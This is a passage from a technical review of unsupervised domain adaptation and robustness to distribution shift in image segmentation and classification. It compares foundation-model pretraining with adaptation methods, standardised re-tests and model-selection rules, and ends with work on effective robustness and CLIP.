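Englert and Dubbelman built VFM-UDA++ from similar parts but started from DINOv2. It scored 79.1 with 88 million parameters, compared with 75.9 for MIC with 86 million. Even a version with 27 million scored 76.6. DINOv2 needed a different feature-distance loss. DAFormer's loss uses labels to select pixels, so it works only on game images, and with DINOv2 it lowered the score from 78.1 to 74.0. Comparing the student's features with those of a frozen DINOv2 on both game images and photographs raised the score to 79.1.

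VFM-UDA++ also uses a different decoder, the part that turns features into a segmentation, so its lead over MIC doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining. Englert and Dubbelman made a cleaner comparison by keeping the adaptation method fixed and varying a vision transformer's pretraining. They trained on three labelled synthetic datasets and five unlabelled real ones. With pretraining on the standard ImageNet labels, the transformer scored 72.5 on Cityscapes and 58.6 on WildDash2, a more varied set of road scenes held out of training. With DINOv2 pretraining, it scored 79.1 and 68.0. Better pretraining therefore added 6.6 points on Cityscapes and 9.4 on WildDash2, even though both models had been adapted.

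The contrast is sharper between complete methods. After adaptation from GTA5 to Cityscapes, the largest VFM-UDA++ model led MIC by 3.9 points on Cityscapes (79.8 against 75.9) but by 13.8 on WildDash2 (69.0 against 55.2). Adaptation also helped MIC's network on WildDash2, raising its score from 40.6 with source-only training to 55.2. But it made up for weaker pretraining much better on Cityscapes, the adaptation target, than on WildDash2.

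Two newer adaptation methods score about 77.5 on Cityscapes without a foundation model as the main network, below the 79.8 of VFM-UDA++. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Masked Representation Modeling for Domain-Adaptive Segmentation*, hide parts of the features instead of parts of the image and train the network to fill them in. Adding this to MIC gave 77.5. Cheon and colleagues reached 77.4 using foundation models only to guide training. They averaged DINOv3's features for each class in the game images and trained the student to produce features closer to these averages. They also cleaned up the pseudo-labels with SAM, a foundation model that outlines objects without naming them. Their gains were mostly smaller on stronger starting methods, which they attribute to saturation.

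### What adaptation adds to better features

Wei, Ma and colleagues (*Rein++*, 2025) trained several foundation models with and without target images. Like the original Rein, their method trains small modules inside a frozen network. The version that uses target images adds a teacher model, pasted objects, masked images and outlines from SAM2, SAM's successor. They also report scores for DAFormer and HRDA in both settings. All scores are for transfer from GTA5 to Cityscapes.

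| Network | Without target images | With adaptation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAFormer (ImageNet) | 52.3 | 68.3 | 16.0 |
| HRDA (ImageNet) | 57.4 | 73.8 | 16.4 |
| CLIP, large | 62.4 | 72.0 | 9.6 |
| EVA-02, large | 67.8 | 76.7 | 8.9 |
| DINOv2, large | 70.7 | 76.9 | 6.2 |
| InternVL-C, 6 billion parameters | 71.0 | 77.0 | 6.0 |
| DINOv2, giant | 71.9 | 77.0 | 5.1 |
| Radio, giant | 71.9 | 78.2 | 6.3 |

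Adaptation generally adds less when the pretrained features are better, partly because there is less room to improve. If the highest achievable score is 85, adaptation closed 39% to 52% of the remaining gap for the six foundation models, with no clear trend.

Some of the gain in the foundation-model rows also comes from additional pretraining, because SAM2 is a large pretrained model. Without SAM2's outlines, the adapted DINOv2-L model scored 71.8, only 1.1 points above source-only training. Keeping the outlines but removing the loss on images with pasted objects lowered the score slightly more, to 71.6, so the gain does not come from SAM2 alone, and the parts seem to depend on each other.

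The gain from adaptation also depends on how well researchers train the source-only model. When Wei and colleagues fine-tuned all of DINOv2-L on the game images, it scored 65.7 on Cityscapes. Freezing it and training only the decoder gave 68.1, and Rein's small modules gave 70.7. Adaptation's gain was 6.2 points over the Rein model, but would have been 11.2 over the fully fine-tuned one. EVA-02, however, did better with full fine-tuning (66.3) than when frozen (62.2). Englert and Dubbelman updated all of DINOv2-L's weights, with smaller updates in earlier layers, and reached 71.8. They also used a different decoder, so the smaller updates may not explain the whole improvement over 65.7.

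### The same network with richer source data

The most direct test comes from Englert, Kerssies and Dubbelman (2025), in *What is the Added Value of UDA in the VFM Era?* (VFM stands for vision foundation model). They compared source-only training with UDA across different sets of labelled data, using DINOv2-L and the VFM-UDA++ architecture throughout. They argue that the usual benchmark, with GTA5 as the only source, is unrealistic because developers can now get several synthetic datasets and plenty of labelled images of real streets.

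In the table, UDA always uses unlabelled Cityscapes photographs. SYNTHIA, UrbanSyn and SynScapes are synthetic, while BDD, Mapillary Vistas and ACDC consist of real images.

| Labelled source data | Cityscapes, source-only | Cityscapes, UDA | WildDash2, source-only | WildDash2, UDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA5 | 71.8 | 79.8 | 65.5 | 69.0 |
| GTA5, SYNTHIA, UrbanSyn | 79.7 | 81.5 | 67.3 | 70.7 |
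| GTA5, SYNTHIA, SynScapes | 75.9 | 80.8 | 67.2 | 70.0 |
| BDD | 77.7 | 80.3 | 67.9 | 70.4 |
| BDD, Mapillary Vistas, ACDC | 83.0 | 82.7 | 73.9 | 74.7 |

On Cityscapes, UDA added 8.0 points with GTA5 alone, 1.8 with the first set of three synthetic sources and nothing with the three real ones. The tables give no margins of error, so the 0.3-point loss in the last row could be due to chance. As a rough comparison, a 2026 experiment on bad weather, described below, found standard deviations of up to 1.4 points across repeated runs of a smaller network.

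Simple adaptation improved results much less than the full method. In the simple version, which Englert and colleagues call naive UDA, a source-trained model labels all the photographs once, and a new model trains on the game images and the photographs with those fixed labels. With GTA5 this scored 73.6, only 1.8 points above source-only training. The full method updates its labels throughout training and adds the confidence weights, masked images and feature-distance loss. That loss does not need target images, so a developer could also add it to source-only training. Some of the 8.0-point gain may therefore come from better protection of the pretrained features rather than from the photographs.

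Replacing UrbanSyn with SynScapes, the only difference between the two sets of three synthetic sources, lowered the Cityscapes score by 3.8 points with source-only training but by only 0.7 with UDA. Englert and colleagues suggest that the target photographs make UDA less dependent on the source. They consider this a key finding because it is one of the few cases with several sources where UDA improves substantially on source-only training.

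On WildDash2, source-only training scored 67.3 with UrbanSyn and 67.2 with SynScapes, so UrbanSyn seems to suit Cityscapes in particular rather than real streets in general. UDA's small gain of 1.8 points on Cityscapes may therefore depend on a lucky match between source and target. A developer with another target city would need labelled images from it to know whether a synthetic dataset matched it as well.

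### Robustness beyond the target

Englert and colleagues included WildDash2 to check whether adapting to a narrow target reduces a model's accuracy on other street scenes. UDA scored higher than source-only training on WildDash2 in every row of the table, although the models adapted only to Cityscapes. Richer synthetic data hardly reduced the gain, which was 3.5 points with GTA5 alone and 3.4 with GTA5, SYNTHIA and UrbanSyn. The Cityscapes results alone would suggest that the richer data removed most of UDA's benefit.

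A likely reason is that real photographs help a model trained only on rendered images, wherever they come from. This would also explain why the gain fell to 0.8 points with three labelled real datasets. Source-only training on those datasets scored 73.9 on WildDash2, higher than the 71.3 scored by the best model trained on synthetic labels with UDA.

The WildDash2 score of 71.3 came from adapting to a mixture of Cityscapes and four other unlabelled real datasets. In most cases, more unlabelled photographs barely changed the results. With GTA5 labels, the Cityscapes score went from 79.8 to 79.5 when extra Cityscapes photographs were added, and to 80.3 when the four other datasets were added instead. With labels from GTA5, SYNTHIA and UrbanSyn, the score stayed at 81.5 with the extra Cityscapes photographs and fell to 81.3 with the four other datasets. The exception was the label set that included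 SynScapes, where the broader mixture raised the Cityscapes score from 80.8 to 82.2 and the WildDash2 score from 70.0 to 71.3. UDA-Bench, a standardised re-test of adaptation methods, also found limited gains from more unlabelled target data.

### A small number of target labels

Developers of self-driving cars can usually label some images from a new place. Englert and colleagues therefore tested both approaches with labels for 186 Cityscapes images, a sixteenth of the training set. They fine-tuned the source-only models on these images, and trained the UDA models on them too, together with pseudo-labels for the rest of the Cityscapes photographs.

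| First stage | Second stage | Cityscapes | WildDash2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three synthetic sources | 186 labels | 83.0 | 70.0 |
| Three synthetic sources with UDA | 186 labels and unlabelled photographs | 85.1 | 71.5 |
| Three synthetic sources | All Cityscapes labels | 85.1 | 72.2 |
| Three real sources | 186 labels | 83.5 | 71.7 |
| Three real sources with UDA | 186 labels and unlabelled photographs | 84.7 | 73.8 |
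| Three real sources | All Cityscapes labels | 84.7 | 73.5 |

On Cityscapes, UDA with a sixteenth of the labels (186 images) matched training on all of them. The unlabelled photographs also helped preserve robustness when the source images were real. Fine-tuning the source-only model on the 186 labelled images raised its Cityscapes score by 0.5 points and lowered its WildDash2 score by 2.2, from 73.9 to 71.7. The UDA model gained 2.0 points on Cityscapes and lost 0.9 on WildDash2. The drop on WildDash2 resembles CLIP's loss of robustness when it is fine-tuned on ImageNet.

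Cityscapes labels helped a great deal. VFM-UDA++ scored 83.5 when trained on 186 labelled Cityscapes images and the other photographs without labels, with no source dataset. No model in these experiments scored as high without any Cityscapes labels. Labelling 186 images takes roughly 280 hours, at about 90 minutes per image.

A few labels may help so much partly because they show how Cityscapes defines its categories. Englert and Dubbelman found that the official labels mark a fence as a solid surface in some images and mark its separate bars in others. They also found a motorbike labelled as a bicycle and a person with no label. A model they trained on labelled real datasets other than Cityscapes scored 83.0, which is 2.0 points below one trained on Cityscapes. They suggest that part of this gap comes from differences in labelling rather than in how the streets look. A model cannot learn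 a dataset's labelling rules from unlabelled photographs, so UDA may have little left to gain once it scores near 83.

### Fog, snow and night

Adaptation should help more in bad weather, since pretraining datasets contain fewer images of it. In the usual test, a model trained on Cityscapes, which was photographed in clear weather, is adapted to ACDC, which has 4,006 images divided evenly between night, fog, rain and snow.

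*ICM* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combined MIC with DINOv3 and added a step for large surfaces such as road and sky, which fog or snow can make hard to tell apart. This step divides an image into 64 patches and replaces pixels in patches where the teacher is not confident with pixels of the same class from patches where it is. The labels stay the same, and the student has to give the same prediction as before. The method scored 75.7 on ACDC's test images, compared with 70.4 for the original MIC. The copying added 1.3 to 2.0 points to MIC with DINOv3, so most of the improvement came from the stronger network. Li and colleagues suspect that the method works less well in severe darkness, where sky and trees look alike.

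They give no source-only score for DINOv3, so their experiment cannot show the total effect of adaptation. Wei and colleagues do report source-only scores on ACDC, but their validation and test results conflict on how much adaptation helps. On the 406 validation images, source-only training of DINOv2-L scored 71.9 and the best adapted model scored 76.9. On the 2,000 test images, a source-only model scored 77.6, while an adapted DINOv2-L scored 77.7 and the adapted giant version 78.4. The source-only model in the test comparison was trained with a larger batch size than the one in the validation comparison. Wei and colleagues also do not name its network, so the test comparison may be between models of different sizes.

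All three test scores are higher than the 75.7 that Li and colleagues present as the best so far, and one comes from a model trained without any ACDC images. Strong pretraining clearly helps in bad weather. It will remain uncertain whether adaptation still adds to that benefit until someone trains the same DINOv3 network with and without the unlabelled ACDC images and scores both on the test set.

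### Whether adaptation is worth the trouble for driving

Englert and colleagues, who develop UDA methods, doubt that their results justify using UDA widely in self-driving cars. UDA usually adds only a few points over source-only training of a foundation model, and it complicates training. They expect source-only training to keep improving as foundation models do. UDA helps most when there are few labelled source images and the target is very different, conditions they think are rare in mainstream driving.

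Adaptation requires extra computation only during training. In Wei and colleagues' measurements with DINOv2-L, source-only training took 9.3 hours on one graphics processor and adaptation took 16.7, although the batch sizes differed. In VFM-UDA++, the teacher is not used after training, so the adapted model runs as fast as the source-only one.

The best argument for keeping UDA is that it protects against a poor match between the labelled data and the target. Source-only training works well if the labelled data cover the target, but developers can rarely guarantee that in advance. In every comparison with synthetic sources, UDA scored higher than source-only training on both Cityscapes and WildDash2, and its score fell only a little when the source suited Cityscapes less well. Synthetic data will probably stay useful because developers can generate rare and dangerous situations that cars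 seldom record. With varied real labels, UDA did not improve on source-only training on Cityscapes and gained less than a point on WildDash2, so in that case the money may be better spent on labelling a few hundred images from the target.

All of this evidence concerns one task, and Englert and colleagues' comparison uses Cityscapes as its main target and tests only one family of pretrained networks. DINOv2's pretraining images may also include similar street scenes, which would favour source-only training. The results may not carry over to targets unlike anything in the pretraining data, such as the microscope images on which Odonnat and colleagues found that even large vision models perform poorly. Source-only training would benefit much less from pretraining on such targets, but the model's pseudo-labels would also be worse, so adaptation would not necessarily do better.

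## Standardised re-tests of adaptation methods

Englert and colleagues compared source-only training with one adaptation method on one kind of task. Other groups have rerun many methods, giving each the same network, data and tuning budget. In these re-tests, the methods usually help less than their original papers reported, and they may not help at all when a developer has to choose settings without target labels.

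### How target labels inflate scores

UDA assumes that no target labels are available, but developers must still choose a method, its settings and a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model saved partway through training. Suppose a source-only model classifies 64% of target images correctly and an adaptation run produces three checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | Source accuracy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
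| Early | 90 | 66 |
| Middle | 92 | 71 |
| Late | 94 | 60 |

A researcher with target labels picks the middle checkpoint and reports a gain of 7 points, while a developer who sees only source accuracy picks the late checkpoint and loses 4 points.

Using target labels to choose a model inflates its score even when all the candidates are equally good. If 100 models each have a true accuracy of 70%, their scores on 400 test images have a standard error of 2.3 points. The best score will be about 76% on average if the models' errors are independent. Models trained in similar ways make similar errors, so the real inflation is smaller.

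Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, examined 49 papers from leading conferences. Official code was available for 35, and in 30 of those it used the full set of target labels to choose models. Six papers named a published label-free rule for choosing models, but the code for five of them used target labels.

Baselines also differ. In *UDA-Bench*, Kalluri, Ravichandran and Chandraker (2024) took the public code for several methods, switched off the adaptation and trained on the source data alone. The results should have matched but varied considerably. One codebase used a deeper classifier, another tested ten crops of each image, and a third altered the source images more strongly.

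Papers from 2026 still use different set-ups. *VT-DUDA* (2026) tests its method on ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, while the main comparison in *Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) starts from random weights. On the shift from Amazon product pictures to webcam images in Office-31, the latter's source-only model scored 10.1% and DANN scored 16.4%. With an ImageNet-pretrained network, Musgrave and colleagues got 77.4% and 91.7%. The training recipes differ too, but pretraining clearly mattered more than adaptation here, and DANN raised the score more with pretraining than without it.

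### Plain training as a baseline

The first large re-test concerned domain generalisation, where developers have no target data. For *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a shared testbed called DomainBed and trained 45,900 networks on seven image datasets. Each dataset has several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches, and they held out one domain at a time for testing. They compared plain training on the pooled domains with eight specialised methods. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method and repeated the entire study three times to see how much the results varied by chance.

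With settings chosen by accuracy on new images from the training domains, plain training averaged 67.0% on the unseen domains, while the specialised methods ranged from 65.5% to 67.2%. Plain training also beat the best published scores on four datasets, including Office-Home, a set of everyday objects in four styles, where it scored 67.5% against 65.5%. Part of that lead comes from the network, because most earlier work on two of the datasets had used a smaller one, so the result does not refute the earlier papers. It does show that their methods add little to a strong baseline.

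Sagawa, Koh and colleagues tested whether unlabelled data help with distribution shifts from real applications (*Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, 2021). They added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight WILDS datasets. They chose the methods' settings using labelled data from a third distribution, such as a hospital that appears in neither the training nor the test data. This avoids using test labels but requires more labelled data than unsupervised domain adaptation assumes.

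| Task | Plain training | DANN | FixMatch | Noisy Student | SwAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours, new hospital | 82.0 | 68.4 | 71.0 | 86.7 | 91.4 |
| Land use, later satellite images | 34.8 | 34.6 | 32.1 | 37.8 | 36.3 |
| Animals, new camera locations | 32.2 | 31.9 | 31.0 | 32.1 | 29.0 |

Depending on the row, the table reports average accuracy, accuracy in the worst region, or an average score over species. FixMatch and Noisy Student both train on pseudo-labels. FixMatch updates them in every batch from the start, while Noisy Student first finishes training a teacher and then relabels only occasionally. SwAV pretrains the network on the unlabelled images before ordinary fine-tuning on the source labels. The largest gain in the table therefore came from using target images for pretraining rather than for alignment.

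On the other five datasets, which cover poverty, wheat, molecules, online comments and product reviews, no method clearly beat plain training. Faulty code is an unlikely cause, because all but one of the methods beat plain training on a standard DomainNet test of adapting from photographs to sketches. Success on that kind of benchmark poorly predicted success on these more realistic shifts.

Musgrave and colleagues re-tested methods from 20 papers on 19 transfers, trying 100 random combinations of settings for each method and transfer. They used target labels to choose among these combinations, as most of the original code did. Even so, 7 of the 29 variants averaged below the 62.6% of source-only training on Office-Home. DANN averaged 65.7% and entropy minimisation 66.7%. The best method, MCC, which penalises predictions that confuse classes, averaged 69.8%.

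The next table gives the largest lead, in percentage points, that the best method had over each baseline on any single transfer.

| Dataset | Baseline | Papers from 2021 | Re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-31 | Source-only | 26.5 | 16.4 |
| Office-31 | DANN | 15.7 | 5.6 |
| Office-Home | Source-only | 32.5 | 12.7 |
| Office-Home | DANN | 20.3 | 7.9 |

Other methods' leads over DANN shrank by more than half, probably because few authors had retuned this older method. Musgrave and colleagues used the same optimiser and batch size throughout and concede that this may have reduced some methods' performance.

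### Choosing settings without target labels

Several rules try to predict target accuracy from unlabelled data. One of them, information maximisation, computes

score = H(average prediction) − average of H(prediction),

where H is entropy. The score is high when a model is confident about each image but spreads its predictions over many classes.

Musgrave and colleagues used such rules to choose the method, settings and checkpoint together on 11 transfers. Choosing with target labels gave an average accuracy of 82.6%. Choosing by information maximisation gave 68.7%, even after they had discarded models with low source accuracy. Source-only training averaged 71.5% on a different split of the target images, so the models chosen by information maximisation were probably no better than unadapted ones. Another rule, soft neighbourhood density, chose models that performed at chance on every transfer.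 It favours models that place each image's features close to those of many other images, so a model that gives every image the same features scores very well.

The losses were smaller when the method was fixed in advance. With MCC, the average loss was 3.3 points when models were chosen by DEV, a rule that weights source errors by how much each source example resembles the target. Most other combinations of method and rule were less reliable. *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) likewise found that even the best rules often picked adapted models that did worse than unadapted ones.

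*SKADA-Bench* (Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2024) tested selection rules beyond images, using 20 methods that adapt a classifier on fixed features. Circular validation correlated best with target accuracy, at 0.71. It adapts from source to target, labels the target data with the adapted model, then adapts back and checks how many true source labels it recovers. Source accuracy weighted towards target-like examples correlated at 0.56, while DEV, prediction entropy and soft neighbourhood density were at 0.06 or below.

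These correlations pool many datasets, so they partly reflect differences in difficulty between datasets, which don't help a developer who has only one. A nearly perfect score under the two best rules could correspond to any accuracy from 50% to 100%. Some methods scored up to 10 points lower than they did with selection on target labels.

Choosing a model without target labels is also a problem in medical imaging. Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging*, chose among nine methods and 1,350 checkpoints for each transfer between sets of brain scans or chest X-rays. Selection with target labels gave 90.8%, the best existing label-free rule 81.5%, and their own rule 84.5%. Their rule takes the checkpoint that each existing rule selects for each method, averages the predictions of these checkpoints to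 label every image provisionally, and picks the checkpoint that agrees best with those labels.

Part of the remaining gap is probably luck. Some of the brain datasets have only 400 to 500 scans, and only a fifth of those were used to measure accuracy. The best of 1,350 scores on so few scans will be too high. The comparison also has no source-only model, so it does not show whether the selected models were better than one without adaptation.

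### When class proportions change

Zhao and colleagues' lower bound implies that aligning features causes errors when classes differ in frequency between domains. *RLSbench* tested this on 14 datasets of images, text and tables. It resampled the target classes to vary how far their proportions differed from the source's, which gave 560 source-target pairs. It then compared 13 methods by training more than 30,000 models.

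Many methods improved on source-only training when the proportions were similar. On images, under the most severe shifts, every method except Noisy Student often did worse than source-only training. These failures are consistent with the theory, but they also occurred with pseudo-labelling and test-time adaptation, which the bound does not cover.

A two-step correction helped in nearly every case. Before each pass through the data, the team sampled the source and target so that all classes were equally common, using pseudo-labels for the target. After training, they estimated the target's true class proportions and used them to reweight the predictions, as in the standard correction for label shift.

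The correction often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 points under large shifts and changed it by less than half a point when proportions stayed the same. It also beat methods designed specifically for such shifts. The best method varied by data type. FixMatch with the correction did best on images, and a class-aware version of DANN did best on tables. Source-only training with reweighted predictions, which does not adapt the features, did best on text.

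Lalou and colleagues saw the same weakness in small simulated datasets. Some of the methods they tested use optimal transport, which moves the source examples onto the target examples over the shortest total distance. When the appearance of the classes changed, three of these methods raised accuracy from 66% to 81–82%, about as good as training on target labels. But they lowered it from 85% to 57–60% when only the class proportions changed.

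### Stronger networks and more unlabelled data

Kalluri and colleagues also varied the network. When adapting from photographs to clip art, the best method improved on source-only training by 20% in relative terms with a ResNet-50, but by 7% with Swin, a newer transformer of similar size pretrained on the same ImageNet data. Source-only Swin scored 55.5%, compared with 54.5% for the best adapted ResNet-50. The researchers kept the settings recommended in the methods' original papers, which mostly used ResNet-50. These may not suit Swin, which could explain part of the difference in gains. Adaptation also added less to stronger networks in segmentation.

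They then pretrained separate networks on a million images each from ImageNet, a collection of places and a collection of wildlife. For a shift from bird photographs to drawings, wildlife pretraining raised source-only accuracy from 50.2% to 58.8%, and adaptation raised it further, to as much as 67.5%. For recognising places in Asia after training on places in the United States, the right pretraining raised accuracy from 34.6% to 42.0%, but all four adaptation methods lowered accuracy with all three kinds of pretraining.

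Extra unlabelled data made little difference. In most cases, training with a quarter of the target images gave accuracy within one point of training with all of them, whereas doubling the labelled source data raised accuracy by up to 10 points. Kalluri and colleagues see a conflict with the theory of Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in which more unlabelled data lower the error bound. But the extra data reduce only the bound's sampling term, not the source error, the true divergence between the domains or λ, so the theory also allows accuracy to level off. The plateau conflicts more with the hope that cheap unlabelled data can replace labels.

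Re-tests with foundation models are still few and small. Tran, Lahni and colleagues (*Is Domain Adaptation Always Helpful?*, 2026) froze several language models and trained a small network on their features to classify product and restaurant reviews as positive or negative. On movie reviews, adaptation changed each model's score by at most 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. On financial news, it raised the smallest Qwen model's score from 0.309 to 0.637. The adaptation method DANN lowered the score of FinBERT, a model already trained on financial text, from 0.902 to 0.796.

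This fits the idea that adaptation helps when pretraining has not covered the target and can damage features when it has, but the results are too unstable to establish it. The financial test had only 93 sentences, and always answering "positive" would have scored about 0.38, more than the smallest model scored before adaptation. With the same three adaptation losses, the largest Qwen model scored 0.944 when the researchers adapted it to movie reviews first and 0.428 when they did not.

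*Who Needs Labels?* (2026) uses the same DINOv3 network for every method, which keeps the choice of network from confounding its comparisons. But it fine-tunes the whole network for UDA and freezes it after adaptation for the rival approach, so the results also reflect the difference between fine-tuning and freezing.

### Several shifts at once

Real shifts seldom occur alone. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained over 100,000 models to compare 26 approaches, none of which used target data. In controlled datasets, they combined misleading correlations, rare attributes and attributes missing from training. For example, a training set of faces might link gender with hair colour and also contain no smiling people. Accuracy usually fell as more shifts were combined, but misleading correlations were already so hard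 that adding other shifts barely lowered it further.

ImageNet pretraining raised a ResNet-18's score from 62.4% to 81.5% on the controlled datasets and from 53.9% to 61.6% on three real ones, including the tumour and animal images from WILDS. Larger networks did better on the real data only with pretraining. The much deeper ResNet-101 scored 67.5% with pretraining and 47.0% without it.

Simple image alterations such as random crops and colour changes gave the best results overall, and Jeon and colleagues conclude that specialised methods add little. On real data, some of those methods did better than this conclusion suggests. With the pretrained ResNet-18, ADA, which generates difficult training images, scored 69.7%, compared with 70.3% for the best set of alterations.

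Seven vision-language models from 2024 or earlier averaged 82.3% on the controlled datasets and 32.2% on the real ones. The models were tested without fine-tuning or fitting a classifier to their features, so this is weak evidence about foundation models as a starting point for training.

### Gains that re-tests can miss

Developers of new methods object that a poor selection rule can hide a real gain. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) argues that DomainBed may understate existing methods because misleading correlations in the validation images favour the wrong models. Results on one DomainBed dataset, of coloured digits whose colour predicts the label differently in each domain, support this. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features on which the same final classifier is best in every training domain, which should make it ignore colour. Under the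 standard selection rule, IRM scored 51.8% and plain training 52.0%. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings using target labels, IRM scored 70.2% and plain training 58.5%.

IRM had therefore produced better models, but the standard rule did not select them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method without a way to choose its settings is incomplete. They are right for a developer with no target labels, but one who can label a few hundred target examples can use them to select the better models. Musgrave and colleagues point out that such labels could also be used for training.

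Some gains remain when selection uses no target labels, particularly on data other than photographs. In Lalou and colleagues' tests on newsgroup posts, a simple linear transformation of the source features raised accuracy from 59% to 82%, and two other methods reached 97%. On recordings of brain signals, aligning the features' covariances raised accuracy from 55% to 62%. On Amazon reviews, whose class proportions differ between domains, no method improved on source-only training and several did worse. The researchers chose the selection rule for each method by its average target accuracy across all the real datasets, so the reported gains may be slightly too high.

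## Comparisons across hundreds of trained models

In the re-tests, researchers trained every model from scratch under the same conditions. Another approach is to collect models that other people have already trained, test them all on the same shifted data and look for patterns. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. Most techniques for making models robust did not help with shifts between real collections of photographs. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, and much of the later work is about why that helps.

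### Effective robustness

A model that does better on ImageNet usually does better on shifted images too, so accuracy under shift reflects both robustness and general quality. Suppose one model scores 80% on ImageNet and 75% on a shifted set, and another scores 90% and 76%. The second is slightly more accurate on the shifted set, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first.

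To separate the two, Taori and colleagues took 78 standard models, trained on ImageNet without any special robustness technique, and fitted a curve β that predicts a model's shifted accuracy from its ImageNet accuracy. A model's effective robustness is its distance above this curve:

ρ = acc(shifted) − β(acc(ImageNet)).

One example is NoisyStudent, a large network also trained on 300 million images from a private Google collection. On ImageNetV2, a close replica of the ImageNet test set, the curve predicts that a model with NoisyStudent's ImageNet accuracy will lose 8.6 points. NoisyStudent lost 7.5, so its effective robustness is 8.6 − 7.5 = 1.1 points. This was among the better results, but most of the predicted drop remained.

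A technique can also raise effective robustness while making a model less accurate under distribution shift. Models trained to resist adversarial attacks were on average 6.7 points above the curve on a test that scores a model's worst prediction among several nearly identical video frames. But ResNet-50s trained this way were on average 8.5 points less accurate on that test than a ResNet-50 with ordinary training. Taori and colleagues therefore also report the change in accuracy relative to the ordinary model, which they call relative robustness, and look for techniques that improve both kinds of robustness.

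The collection included 86 models built or trained for robustness, often against synthetic shifts such as added noise, blur or adversarial changes. On seven natural shifts, which use unmodified images, most of these models scored close to what their accuracy on the standard test set predicted. Effective robustness, the accuracy beyond that prediction, carried over poorly from synthetic shifts to natural ones. Its correlation with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was only 0.24 for image corruptions and −0.05 for adversarial attacks. Some models did better on the restyled images of ImageNet-R, where one trained with a combination of image alterations scored 11.2 points above the prediction.

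Extra training data helped more often, but not reliably. On ImageNetV2, a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes was 2.1 points above the curve, and several trained on a billion Instagram images were 1.5 points above it, but another network trained on the same Google collection as NoisyStudent was 0.2 points below it. When Taori and colleagues trained models on random fractions of ImageNet, down to one thirty-second, accuracy fell but effective robustness did not change. More images of the same kind therefore do not seem to increase effective robustness, at least at this scale.

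A survey of existing models covers many techniques, so it is good evidence that most of them fail to beat the trend. It is much weaker evidence about why a particular model succeeds. A network trained on a billion Instagram images usually also differs from the others in size, labels and training recipe, and only retraining with one of these changed at a time can show which difference matters.

### Accuracy on the line

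In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models to see how widely the trend holds. They plotted each model's OOD accuracy against its ID accuracy, rescaling both with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. On many shifts the points fell almost exactly on a straight line. The line accounted for 99.5% of the variation among 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on its replica CIFAR-10.1, and for 98.4% when the shift was to satellite images from later years. Nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests fell on the same line as deep networks. Training for longer or on fewer images changed a model's ID and OOD accuracy together, so the model stayed on the line.

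The error bound of Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues does not predict this regularity, since it allows a wide range of target errors for any source error. Miller and colleagues offer a simple model that does. There are two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, and the inputs of each class scatter around a centre yμ with standard deviation σ in every direction. The shift multiplies μ by α, multiplies σ by γ and also moves μ in a random direction. Before the shift, a linear classifier with weights θ has accuracy

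Φ(θ·μ / (σ|θ|)).

If the inputs have very many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to θ, so the random movement barely affects accuracy. What remains is

Φ⁻¹(acc_OOD) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc_ID).

Every linear classifier therefore falls close to the same line, regardless of how it was trained. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier with 90% ID accuracy has about 81.5% OOD accuracy, and one with 99% has about 94.8%.

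The argument requires the classifier to be independent of the direction of the shift. Pretraining data that contain information about the shift can break this independence and put a model above the line. ImageNet pretraining moved models further along the same line on satellite images and CIFAR-10, but pretrained models followed a different line on wildlife photographs from new camera locations. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's varied viewpoints help with new camera positions but not with satellite images, which are always taken from directly overhead.

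Under some shifts, there is no clear linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. Among models with 95% in-distribution accuracy on tumour images, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images also weakened the relationship, with a linear fit explaining only 44% of the variation. When the noise had the same covariance as the images, the fit explained 93%, which is consistent with the simple theoretical model.

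Higher ID accuracy can also come with lower accuracy under shift. When Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, for example, its ImageNet accuracy rose but its accuracy under shift fell. A misleading cue can have the same effect. Suppose that colour indicates the right label in 90% of training images but only 10% of target images, while shape indicates it in 75% of both. A model that relies on colour scores 90% on the training images and 10% on the target images, while one that relies on shape scores 75% on both. Choosing the model with the best ID accuracy works well for the satellite images, but here it would select the colour model, which does much worse on the target images.

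### Why CLIP is above the line

Most ImageNet models lose about 12 points on ImageNetV2, while CLIP without fine-tuning loses about 6. CLIP differs from them in the number and sources of its training images, its use of captions, its loss and its text prompts. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested these differences separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*.

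To test whether captions make models more robust, researchers recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs from Flickr. They trained one set of models on these texts with CLIP's method and another on the ordinary class labels. Both sets followed the same trend, so learning from language had not made the models more robust. However, the best caption-trained model reached only 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet and about 3% on sketches, so a small benefit would be hard to see.

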